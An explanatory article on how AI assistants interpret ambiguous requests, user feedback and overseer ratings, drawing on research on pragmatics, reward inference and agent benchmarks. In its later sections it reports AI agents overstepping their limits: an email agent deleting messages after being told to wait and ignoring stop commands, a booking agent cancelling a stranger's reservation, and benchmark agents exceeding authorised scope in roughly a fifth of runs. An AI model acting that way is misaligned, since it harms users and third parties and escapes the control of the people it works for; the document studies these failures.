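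In another test, on 237 conversations that had gone badly, the researchers replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and the same replacement didn't always have the same effect. When the researchers ran 60 of the strongest replacements three times each, 43 gave the same kind of result every time. Early commitment is therefore a cause of bad results, but there is no simple rule for which replies to remove.

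### Withdrawing an inference

A listener who has read too much into a message needs to be able to drop the inference. Grice held that implicatures are *cancelable*, meaning that a speaker can withdraw one without contradicting what they said. In his petrol example, the passer-by who mentions a garage round the corner implies that it is open, but could still add "but it's shut today". A speaker's behaviour can also show that a listener should stop drawing an inference, even if the speaker never says so.

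*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., March 2026) tested whether models learn this from experience. A model builds structures from coloured blocks for two speakers. An instruction might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to their left. The natural inference is that the two blocks should also be blue. This kind of inference is always right for "Pragmatic Pia", but for "Literal Lisa" it is wrong in 8 of the 12 instructions that leave something out. After each attempt, the model learns what the speaker wanted.

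In one version, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.28 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.1. The models remained confident about complete instructions from either speaker, which is right, because Lisa's literal words were always reliable.

In the other version, a correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. For each instruction, the model could give up 5 points to ask one question, and it would get a correct answer. A mistake is 20 points worse than a correct structure, so under the earlier rule, asking is worthwhile when the usual inference has less than a .75 chance of being right. For Pia's incomplete instructions, that chance is 1, so asking always loses 5 points. For Lisa's, it is one third, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average. A model that had learned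 this difference between the two speakers would ask Pia almost nothing and ask Lisa about nearly all 12.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to that strategy. GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence the most, yet it asked Lisa no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything that was missing. When the models described the speakers afterwards, they said Lisa left out more information, although both speakers left out the same amount. They had noticed that Lisa was harder to follow but were wrong about why.

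People did somewhat better in an earlier experiment with the same instructions. The 40 people who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of instructions with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. The comparison is rough, because these people never received an answer and lost no points for asking.

The game is very controlled, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will act on the doubts it states. In the old drafts example, reporting lower confidence after the correction would not be enough. The next time this user says "old", the assistant should either prefer the reading about dates or ask.

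### Faulty requests over several turns

The block game has only one kind of gap. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered four kinds of fault by altering tasks that models had already shown they could do. A request could hide the user's goal, rest on a false assumption, lack a necessary detail or use ambiguous words. Seven models worked either directly in an operating system or database, or through outside services whose inner workings they couldn't inspect. In some runs, they could ask a simulated user questions.

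When the models couldn't ask questions, their average score in operating systems and databases fell by between 41% and 50%, depending on what was wrong with the request. Some loss was inevitable, as with ClarEval's unclear problems, so the effect of allowing questions is more informative. Questions raised the average by about 19 percentage points when a detail was missing and 15 when the wording was ambiguous, but by only 9 or 10 when the request hid the goal or rested on a false assumption. Someone who notices that a date is missing knows what to ask, but a request based on a false assumption can look complete. The gains from questions exclude GPT-5.2, whose scores without questions differ between two of the paper's tables.

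When models used the outside services, asking questions made the results worse, by 25 points on average for ambiguous wording. Bao and colleagues found that after switching to conversation, models sometimes failed to return to the strict format that the services required. The models also treated technical errors as unclear instructions and gave up. These failures leave the user without a result, though they come more from handling the conversation badly than from misunderstanding the user.

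Simulated users who avoided giving details were the hardest to help. The average success rate with them was about 57%, compared with more than 67% with hurried or precise users.

Most seriously, when a request contained a false assumption or lacked a detail, the models took a high-risk action without first clarifying in more than 70% of the relevant cases. The user can correct the misreading in a later message but may not be able to recover what the model has already deleted.

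### The instruction to wait

In February 2026, an email agent began deleting messages in bulk after its user had told it to take no action without her approval. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), an essay for Tech Policy Press, recounts the case. Yue, a researcher at Meta, had given the agent, OpenClaw, access to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. When it started deleting messages, she sent several commands to stop from her phone, but it continued until she shut the program down by hand.

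According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped the instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it often summarizes a long history, and the summary can keep the task ("clean up the inbox") but lose the condition attached to it. Huang's account is short and second-hand, so it can't establish exactly how this happened. It also doesn't explain why the commands to stop had no effect. Those commands were clear, and the lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting but not why it continued.

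Forgetting a condition is more dangerous than forgetting most other details. If an assistant forgets which report the user was discussing, it may notice that it doesn't know which drafts to delete. But if it forgets "wait for my approval", the remaining instruction looks complete. Applying Bayes' rule can't correct this, because the calculation no longer includes the message that would have changed the answer.

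### Restating, recording and starting again

The simplest remedy is to restate the goal. Laban and colleagues tried repeating all the earlier requirements with every new message, which improved results by 15 to 20%. Restating everything once at the end also helped, but neither method matched giving the model the whole task at once, perhaps because the old wrong answers were still in the conversation. Warning the model that the task would arrive in pieces improved results by only about 1%, and making its choice of words less random didn't solve the problem either.

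Another approach is to keep a shorter or separate account of the conversation. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of this on GPT-4o-mini:

| What the model worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original task, all at once | 86.9 |
| One piece per message | 53.6 |
| The same, with a summary | 54.7 |
| The same, with a store of facts about the user | 56.5 |
| An instruction rewritten by a second model | 73.9 |

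They conclude that remembering is not the same as understanding, which is fair for these tasks. But the conversations were short enough for the model to see all of the user's messages, so a store of facts could add little. We can infer almost nothing from this result about a long job like Yue's, where the model may no longer be able to see the original instruction.

The second model followed rules drawn from earlier failures, such as taking details only from the user's messages. Liu and colleagues describe this as adapting to the individual user, but the simulated users all behaved in much the same way, so the experiment couldn't test that. Much of the gain may have come from collecting the user's requirements in one place. In the original experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 84 on the same four kinds of task when it received a plain list of the pieces, without rewriting.

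Summaries do better in ordinary conversation. Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with one sentence often preserved the quality of the answers while using about an eighth of the context. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues, proposes condensing the history automatically in the background. But average quality is the wrong test of whether summaries preserve the limits a user has set, because a method that works for 99 requests and drops "don't delete anything yet" on the hundredth would score very well.

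Limits therefore belong in a separate record that the software never condenses, preferably in the user's own words. For irreversible actions, the software should also enforce them, for example by making the delete command unavailable until the user has approved a list of files. Huang's essay describes a related proposal from Google DeepMind, in which each step of the agent's plan would carry a statement of what the agent may do. The software also needs to update the record of limits when the user corrects the assistant, or an entry such as "grant report drafts only" will preserve the wrong reading.

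Starting a new conversation removes the model's earlier wrong answers. Laban and colleagues advise users who aren't making progress to have the model combine their requirements into one instruction, then use that instruction to start a new conversation. The user should read the instruction first, because the model may have included its own mistaken assumptions. Starting over also discards any shorthand the user and model have developed, as well as any replies that were helping.

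Starting a new conversation also doesn't undo earlier actions. In the drafts example, the new instruction might be "Delete every draft from before this year, whichever document it belongs to." An assistant given only that sentence would move the right files, but this year's grant drafts would still be in the bin, and the assistant wouldn't know to put them back.

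## Reading feedback as evidence of what an overseer wants

A user who writes "Not those, the ones from last year" has at least indicated which files were wrong. Much of the feedback that developers use to train assistants is less informative. An overseer clicks a thumbs-down, or picks the better of two replies, without explaining why. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the reply was wrong, rambling or rude, and the preferred reply may have won for its length, tone or accuracy. Misreading this feedback also does more harm than a misreading in a single conversation, because training carries the mistake over to every user.

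Suppose an overseer gives a thumbs-down to a reply that is both long and wrong. The assistant considers two explanations, that the overseer dislikes length or that the overseer dislikes error, and gives each a prior of .5. An overseer who dislikes length would reject this reply with probability .6, and one who dislikes error would reject it with probability .8. Multiplying these by the priors gives .30 and .40, so the posteriors are .43 for length and .57 for error. The rating is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other because the reply had both faults.

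The overseer then approves a reply that is long but correct. Someone who dislikes length would do this with probability .3, and someone who dislikes error with probability .8. The probability that the overseer dislikes error rises from .57 to .78, leaving .22 for length. Rejecting another long, wrong reply would have raised the probability for error only to .64. Developers therefore learn more from showing overseers replies for which the two explanations predict different ratings than from collecting more ratings of the same kind.

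If the rejected reply was also condescending and the approved one wasn't, a dislike of condescension would explain both ratings, but as before, the calculation would leave out that explanation if nobody had listed it.

### A choice from a set of options

The likelihoods in this example are invented, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to work them out. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to pick the option that leads to the behaviour they value most. A *reward function*, *R*, gives every possible course of behaviour a number for how much the person wants it, and the assistant has to infer this function. A click or a shove has no value of its own in *R*, so a *grounding*, ψ (psi), translates each option into something the assistant would do. The probability that a person chooses option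 *c* from the set *C* is

$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,R(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp\big(\beta\,R(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

As in the maze game, β sets how reliably people choose the better option. The examples below use illustrative values and a β of 1.

When an overseer chooses between two replies, what the choice shows about their values depends on the reply they rejected. Suppose an overseer values either accuracy or length, and a reply with the quality they value is worth 2 more to them than one without it. If one reply is both longer and more accurate, either type of overseer would choose it with probability .88, so the choice is no evidence of which quality they value. If the replies are equally long, an overseer who values length has no preference and picks the more accurate one half the time. With even odds beforehand, a choice of the more accurate reply then raises the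 probability that the overseer values accuracy to .64.

A person makes a physical correction by pushing a robot off its planned path. The options are all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding turns each push into a path by bending the whole planned path smoothly towards the new position. Suppose a robot is crossing a rug, and the person can push it off the rug, push it further on, or leave it alone. If the person wants to protect the rug, these options are worth 2, −2 and 0 to them, and they push the robot off the rug with probability .87. If they don't care about the rug, all three options are worth the same, and the probability is .33. After the push, the probability that the person cares about the rug rises from .5 to .72. It should probably rise further, because the formula ignores the effort of pushing, and people seldom make that effort without a reason. Every corrected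 path ends in the same place, so, as Jeon and colleagues point out, the push is not evidence about where the person wants the robot to go.

The closest equivalent in text is an overseer's edit to a reply. If the overseer corrects one date but leaves three long paragraphs alone, that is some evidence that they don't mind the length, since they could have shortened the reply while editing it.

A user who can press stop has two options, ending the task with what the assistant has done so far or letting it carry out the rest of its plan. Suppose the user says "Delete the old drafts," which could mean only those of the grant report (reading A) or every draft from before this year (reading B). The assistant follows B. It has deleted some drafts of the grant report and is about to start on other documents when the user presses stop. If the user meant A, carrying on is worth 3 less than stopping,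 and they press stop with probability .95. If they meant B, carrying on is worth 2 more than stopping, and they press stop with probability .12. If A and B were equally likely before the stop, A now has a probability of .89.

The grant drafts that the assistant has already deleted are gone whether or not the user presses stop, so this calculation treats the stop as no evidence about whether the user wanted to keep them. That would be a mistake if the user pressed stop because they had just seen those drafts disappear. An undo button would give the user another option, so stopping the assistant without undoing anything would be some evidence that the earlier deletions were fine.

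β matters too. If it were 4, the same press would leave B with a probability of about .0003, so a user who pressed stop by accident would have all but ruled out what they wanted.

Jeon and colleagues warn that an assistant may misjudge which options a person is choosing among when nobody has shown the person those options explicitly. For example, the alternative to a thumbs-down may be the behavior the person expected, rather than just a thumbs-up. They cite studies which found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. They therefore treat approval as a choice of what the robot did, and disapproval as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. On this account, the same reply could please someone who expected worse and disappoint someone who expected better. A developer who compares ratings from different years may be comparing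 people's expectations as much as the replies.

For instructions in words, the formula is equivalent to the rational speech act model. Jeon and colleagues also suggest treating a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give as evidence. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged it instead, the robot was presumably doing something that a nudge wouldn't fix.

The assistant can combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, but a thumbs-down and a comment about the same error overlap as evidence, so multiplying their likelihoods would count some of that evidence twice.

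### A stated objective as evidence

Developers can also write down what they want as a scoring rule and let the system pursue a high score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the system should treat the rule only as evidence of what its author wants in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a definition of the goal.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, is building a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects the robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so the rule she writes for it doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the rule literally may therefore drive straight into lava.

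*Inverse reward design* works backward from the stated rule *S* to the true objective *R*. It assumes that the author chose a rule that works well in the situations *M* that they were thinking of:

$$P(S \mid R, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,V_R(S,M)\big)$$

Here *V*<sub>R</sub>(*S*, *M*) is how much the author truly values the behaviour that the rule produces in those situations. Alice's rule produces the same behaviour on grass and dirt whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. The rule is therefore equally likely under both objectives, and reading it should leave the robot as unsure about lava as it was before.

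Suppose an overseer, thinking of a private folder, writes a rule that gives an assistant one point for every draft over a year old that it deletes. In that folder, "delete all old drafts" and "delete only my own old drafts" call for the same deletions, so the rule is no evidence about which the overseer wants. If the overseer had tried the rule on a shared folder and kept it, that would be evidence that they wanted all old drafts deleted, including other people's.

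A robot that is unsure about lava may still enter it. If lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises the average will treat it as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample objectives that fit Alice's rule, then choose the path with the highest worst-case value across the sample.

They tested this on small simulated maps. The training maps had no lava, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple versions, where the robot had a sensor for each type of terrain, it avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the rule literally. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it headed for a target that both detected. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and worked from 50 raw measurements per square, but it still mostly avoided lava. All the methods did much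 worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because some lava squares then had the wrong label.

As the paper acknowledges, a robot that avoids everything its author didn't foresee will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires the true objective to be among those the robot considers, and it assumes that authors make random mistakes, though real authors may repeatedly overlook the same kind of thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the author questions. This seems right, because Alice could say in a few seconds whether lava is dangerous.

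### Learning from comments

An overseer who writes a comment can say more than one who clicks, but comments are ambiguous as well. For Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, 104 pairs of people played ten rounds of a game. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around and collect coloured shapes, without knowing what they were worth. The teacher could see the values and typed whatever they liked after each round. The comments fell into three kinds:

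| Kind of comment | Example | What it is about | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | What the learner just did | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | A feature of the objects | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | What the learner could have done | 6% |

Sumers and colleagues built a learner that identifies the kind of comment, works out which colours and shapes it concerns, and scores how positive or negative the wording is. The learner then adjusts its estimates of what those colours and shapes are worth to fit the score. If it has just collected yellow circles and blue squares, "Not a good move" lowers its estimates for both colours and both shapes, because the comment is as ambiguous as a thumbs-down. "I think Yellow is bad" lowers only its estimate for yellow.

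This "literal" learner missed much of what teachers meant. Someone who types only "pink circles" is almost certainly recommending them, but the phrase contains no praise for the software to detect. A "pragmatic" version added two rules based on Grice's maxims. It counted a bare mention as praise, and it gave lower values to everything the teacher hadn't mentioned, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters.

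Sumers and colleagues then had 148 new people each teach either one of these two learners or a small neural network trained on the earlier games. Averaged over the ten rounds, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they could see their score after each round, and the software couldn't. Two simple assumptions about how people talk therefore closed most of the gap between the literal learner and human learners.

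In a further test, Sumers and colleagues gave the pragmatic learner only one kind of comment at a time, drawn from many teachers. It scored 58.2% with descriptive comments, 50.4% with evaluative ones and 31.7% with imperative ones. Yet teachers mostly wrote evaluative comments, and relied on them more as the learner improved. An overseer who writes only "good job" may therefore leave out the information that would help the learner most.

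The rule about unmentioned features worked because the game had only three colours and three shapes, and a helpful teacher could mention the valuable ones. An assistant that applied the same rule to a review of a long report would conclude that the overseer disliked every paragraph they didn't praise. Later work has moved away from such hand-written rules. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes methods in which a language model revises its answer in response to a comment, and developers then train the model on the revised answers.

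### Is the person trying to teach?

The pragmatic learner assumes that the person chose their words to teach it something. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when this kind of assumption is wrong. It distinguishes a *literal* human, who simply does what they want done, from a *pedagogic* human, who chooses actions that will show the robot what they want.

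In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the person takes the pavement, and the robot began with even odds that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is literal now puts that probability at .67. A robot that assumes the person is a teacher becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the robot that assumed a teacher is certain of something false. If the person was a teacher and the robot assumed a literal person, the robot is right but less sure than it could be.

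Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a goal. Let *U* be how well the pair does, with the person's behaviour first and the robot's assumption about it second:

$$U(\text{teacher},\text{teacher}) \ge U(\text{teacher},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal},\text{teacher})$$

The first and third steps hold because the robot responds as well as possible when its assumption about the person is true. The second holds because, by definition, a teacher does at least as well with a literal-minded robot as a literal person would. So wrongly assuming that the person is a teacher can never turn out better than wrongly assuming that the person is literal. The proof doesn't show how large the difference is, and it could be zero.

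They also used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with safe and dangerous colours. Some tried only to score points, while others knew that a learner would see their route. The assumption that people were teaching did worst when they weren't, as the proof predicts. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, it did slightly worse on average than the literal assumption, although the difference could have been due to chance.

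People seem to teach less consistently than the teaching model predicts. It fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people told to teach, while the literal model fit better for about 90% of the others. Simulating this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model to 90%, which explains only part of its poor result. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that this can happen when the model gets better at predicting actions that only one objective would produce. The robot can already interpret those actions, so the improvement doesn't help it with actions that several objectives could explain.

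These findings appear to conflict with the success of the pragmatic learner. The results probably differ because the comments in the shape game were plainly messages to the learner, and Sumers and colleagues had tuned their rules to that game. A route across a grid is also a way to get somewhere. Infants in the earlier experiment made a similar distinction when they learned a word from pointing but not from an ordinary grasp. An assistant can reasonably read a typed comment as a deliberate choice of words. It should be more careful when an overseer lets a mediocre reply pass without comment, because silence might mean approval from a teacher but usually means that the person has moved on.

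### Complaints in chat logs

Companies get a huge amount of feedback without asking for it, because users complain and rephrase their requests during conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They labelled 108 conversations turn by turn, noting where users praised a reply, rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake (with or without a correction) or asked for something that was missing. In later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

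The praise accurately showed what those users wanted, but it was a poor guide to what an overseer wants. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users congratulating models for answering requests the models should have refused.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each reply that a user had complained about, using what the complaint said, and trained two small models on the rewrites. For comparison, they trained the same models on replies that GPT-4o-mini had written from the original question alone. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a set of short questions when trained using the complaints and 6.38 when trained without them. On a set of longer, more detailed requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before any training.

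One explanation they suggest is that the detailed requests were already clear, and that learning to infer unspoken wishes made the model follow explicit instructions less closely. This fits the kind of complaint they describe, in which a user adds a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" A model trained to label the axis from the start learns to do things nobody asked for, which is sensible for labelling axes but not for deleting files.

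Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think that the trouble lies mainly in how researchers measure the benefit. They had a model plant errors in good replies to 500 difficult prompts. For instance, a database command for deleting inactive accounts lost its condition, so that it would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the replies, with different amounts of feedback. This is how often they fixed the error:

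| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is roughly what a thumbs-down provides. It helped the weaker model by about ten percentage points, a useful gain but only a third of what a full correction achieved. The model that wrote this feedback had inserted the errors itself, so the feedback was always right, whereas users' complaints are sometimes wrong.

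Given complaints from real conversations, Gemini fixed 89% of problems, up from 70% without them, and Qwen fixed 53%, up from 26%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the reply written with the feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which reply was better. It chose the reply that fixed the problem in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's, apparently because it gave too much weight to style. Models that need feedback to find a fault may therefore also fail to notice when it has been fixed.

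The result for real complaints is less certain than the one for planted errors. Automatic checks of whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed well with human checks on the planted errors (.81 on a scale that corrects for chance) but poorly on the real ones (.24). Biased judging can't fully explain why Vicuna's score fell on only one set of questions, because the same kind of model graded both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on the feedback, so their findings don't show that training on it would work.

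They also found that many complaints are not about mistakes. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints as ones that should affect the answers other people get, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its classifications. The rest may be useful for the user who made them, but a developer who trained on all the complaints would end up giving vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

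### When graders disagree

Developers often ask several people to grade the same replies, and the graders often disagree. Suppose that six out of ten prefer a short reply and four prefer a longer one with more caveats. Applying the formula for reward-rational choice with one reward function for all ten makes the short reply slightly better, by about .41 with β at 1, and treats the four dissenting votes as noise. But the split may instead reflect real differences, with six people strongly preferring short replies and four strongly preferring long ones. In that case, an assistant trained on the shared reward function will give the four something they dislike every time.

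Asking the same graders again would distinguish these cases. If they all have the same slight preference and choose somewhat at random, each will pick the short reply 60% of the time and give the same answer twice only 52% of the time. If they have different preferences, almost all of them will repeat their first answer.

Stable answers can also come from an unclear instruction. If the developer asked for "the better reply", six graders may have taken this to mean better for a reader in a hurry and four to mean better for a reader who will act on the advice. They might all agree once the developer explains which reader to imagine.

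| Cause of the split | Same graders, asked again | After clearer instructions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Many change their answers | The split remains | Average more ratings |
| Unclear wording | Most repeat their answers | Graders mostly agree | Rewrite the instruction |
| Different values | Most repeat their answers | The split remains | Decide whose preference applies, or serve each group separately |

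A real set of ratings usually contains all three. Averaging works well only for noise, and it hides the other two problems.

Some developers have a language model grade replies against a list of written principles, often called a constitution, but the principles still need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the meaning of an instruction to be "just" will vary with culture, language and era.

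Clear principles may still not specify how to combine them. Suppose the principles ask for accuracy, brevity and politeness, and one reply is more accurate while the other is shorter and more polite. A grader that counts how many principles favor each reply would pick the second, while one that prioritizes accuracy would pick the first. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes measuring this ambiguity by applying the same principles in several ways, such as a majority vote, a ranking of principles or a language model's own judgment, and counting how often the results agree. Where they differ, whoever applies the principles has to decide. The test is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right answers, though graders that share a bias could agree and all be wrong.

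People can also disagree about how to apply a principle that sounds clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) calls a statement *consequentially ambiguous* if people with different values and jobs would disagree about whether a specific action is consistent with it. The paper uses a language model to rate this ambiguity from 1 to 7. For example, "Keep shared folders free of outdated material" has no difficult words, but colleagues who understand it could easily disagree about whether it covers somebody else's two-year-old draft, and each reading is defensible.

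Courts have dealt with ambiguous wording for centuries. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how American law keeps interpretations consistent by ranking some laws above others, following earlier rulings and using established methods of reading a text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on concrete cases from a range of cultures. Decided cases should help a great deal with unclear wording, because a grader can compare a new reply with them.

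They can't do the same for a difference in values. A ruling that short replies are better will make the ten graders consistent, but four will still disagree with it. Jeon and colleagues note that several people may have a stake in a system, and that how to combine their preferences ethically is an open question. They also think that what the system does matters. Adapting to each user may be fine for a home robot, but the designers of a self-driving car may need to fix some limits that no passenger's feedback can change.

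## Inferring limits that the user did not state

An assistant can correctly infer what a user wants and still pursue it in a way the user never allowed. In August 2026, news outlets reported on an Australian who had asked an agent to book his gym classes. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) identifies him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm. The agent was OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude. The gym's booking software had weak access controls, and the agent found it could reserve places weeks before booking was supposed to open.

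Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. In a reply quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent wrote that nothing prevented one customer from cancelling another's reservation, and that it had tested this on the person in first place, so Bird was now third. When Bird asked the agent to put the person back, it apologised and said it couldn't, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

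Bird may have been asking whether the move was possible, or he may have been requesting it, as people do with "Could you close the door?" The agent's word "tested" suits the first reading, but its test cancelled a real person's place, and Bird had not given it permission to do that under either reading.

### Why a probable wish is not a permission

The agent could have been 99% sure that Bird wanted to be at the top of the list, and it would probably have been right. But it also needed to know whether he had allowed it to cancel a stranger's place. The *authorised scope* of a task is the set of actions that the person has allowed, explicitly or by clear implication.

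Some permissions are implied because the task is impossible without them. An assistant told to delete old drafts may open the folder and read the dates. But necessity can't be enough by itself. Bird could only reach the top of the list if the three people ahead of him lost their places or gave them up, so a rule that allows whatever the goal requires would have let the agent remove all three. The assistant should also consider whether the user could properly take the action himself. Bird had no right to cancel a stranger's place, so he couldn't have authorised the agent to do so.

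The earlier rule for deciding whether to ask doesn't cover this case, because it counts only the user's losses. Suppose the agent sees a 10% chance that Bird will mind the removal, with a loss of 5 if he does, and that asking him would mean a loss of 2. The expected loss from acting is 0.5, so under the rule the agent should go ahead. The calculation leaves out the loss to the person who lost their place. The agent could estimate that loss, but it knows nothing about how much the class mattered to them, and they never agreed to let it decide.

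The shared folder raises the same problem. After the user's correction, the assistant was 94% sure that the user meant reading B, every draft from before this year. If some of those drafts belong to a colleague, 94% is only the probability that the user wants them removed.

### A benchmark built from real cases

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents exceed their scope. They begin with an invented user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It gives her the list but has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. She has lost nothing important, so a test that looks only for harm would pass the agent, although she had asked for suggestions and nothing more. (The real email-deletion case was similar, but there the user had also told the agent to wait.)

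The researchers collected 44 real cases of overstepping from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and the actions that went beyond it. In one case, a user wanted help with a programming error and let the agent consult a forum, but the agent posted a reply there from the user's account. The researchers then varied the setting, stakes or source of pressure of these cases to produce 242 more tasks, for a total of 286.

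Every task can be completed without overstepping, and no access control blocks the forbidden action. A simulated user replies if the agent contacts them but never volunteers a warning. Each task also contains one of 14 sources of pressure, five in the user's instructions or settings and nine elsewhere. The right-hand column below shows how some of them might apply to the drafts example.

| Source of pressure | What it might look like |
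|---|---|
| Vague scope | The user asks the assistant to "sort out the drafts" |
| Ambiguous wording | "Old" could refer to dates or to superseded versions |
| An outdated instruction | A note from last month says to delete everything marked "temp" |
| A tempting item nearby | A colleague's outdated draft sits beside the user's |
| An inconvenient proper route | The bin takes one file at a time, but one command erases them all |
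| Someone without authority | A colleague writes that nobody will miss the files |
| A malicious instruction | Text hidden in a document orders the assistant to empty the folder |

Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their scope in 19.2% of them. The rates for the 24 combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and every model overstepped fairly often:

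| Model | Exceeded its scope | Completed the task | Consulted the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 95.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 95.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 83.1% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 94.8% | 30.0% |

The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. This probably overstates the risk in ordinary work, because the researchers started from cases in which an agent had already overstepped and put pressure on the agent in every task. On the other hand, they counted only the oversteps they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

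Of the completed runs, 19.1% included an overstep, so completing a task did not show that the model had stayed within scope. The overstep rate barely changed overall with more reasoning, from 19.3% at low effort to 19.1% at high effort, though it fell for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose for Claude Sonnet 5.

The stakes also seemed to make little difference to how often the agents overstepped. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether overstepping would cause direct harm, the rate was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). This may be partly because developers have put a lot of work into making models resist planted instructions.

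Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't show that asking caused the difference, because a more cautious agent might both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, while a real user might approve some. But in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the first contact came after the first overstep, so asking earlier might help more than the two rates suggest.

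Even people who know what an agent did may disagree about whether it overstepped. A human checker agreed with the benchmark's automatic judge on 97 of 100 runs. In one of the other three, the user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and the AI also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The checker thought permission to send dates covered only dates, while the automatic judge treated the other details as context. Both views are defensible, but scoring the run required choosing one.

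### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at complaints from people who use agents. They gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and developed a list of 23 kinds of failure. A language model then searched the posts for failures in how an agent had handled a task. It found 4,367 posts with at least one, and 6,623 separate descriptions of failures in them. These are the kinds most relevant to scope:

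| What the user complained about | Share of the 6,623 descriptions |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It acted outside the task | 7.5% |
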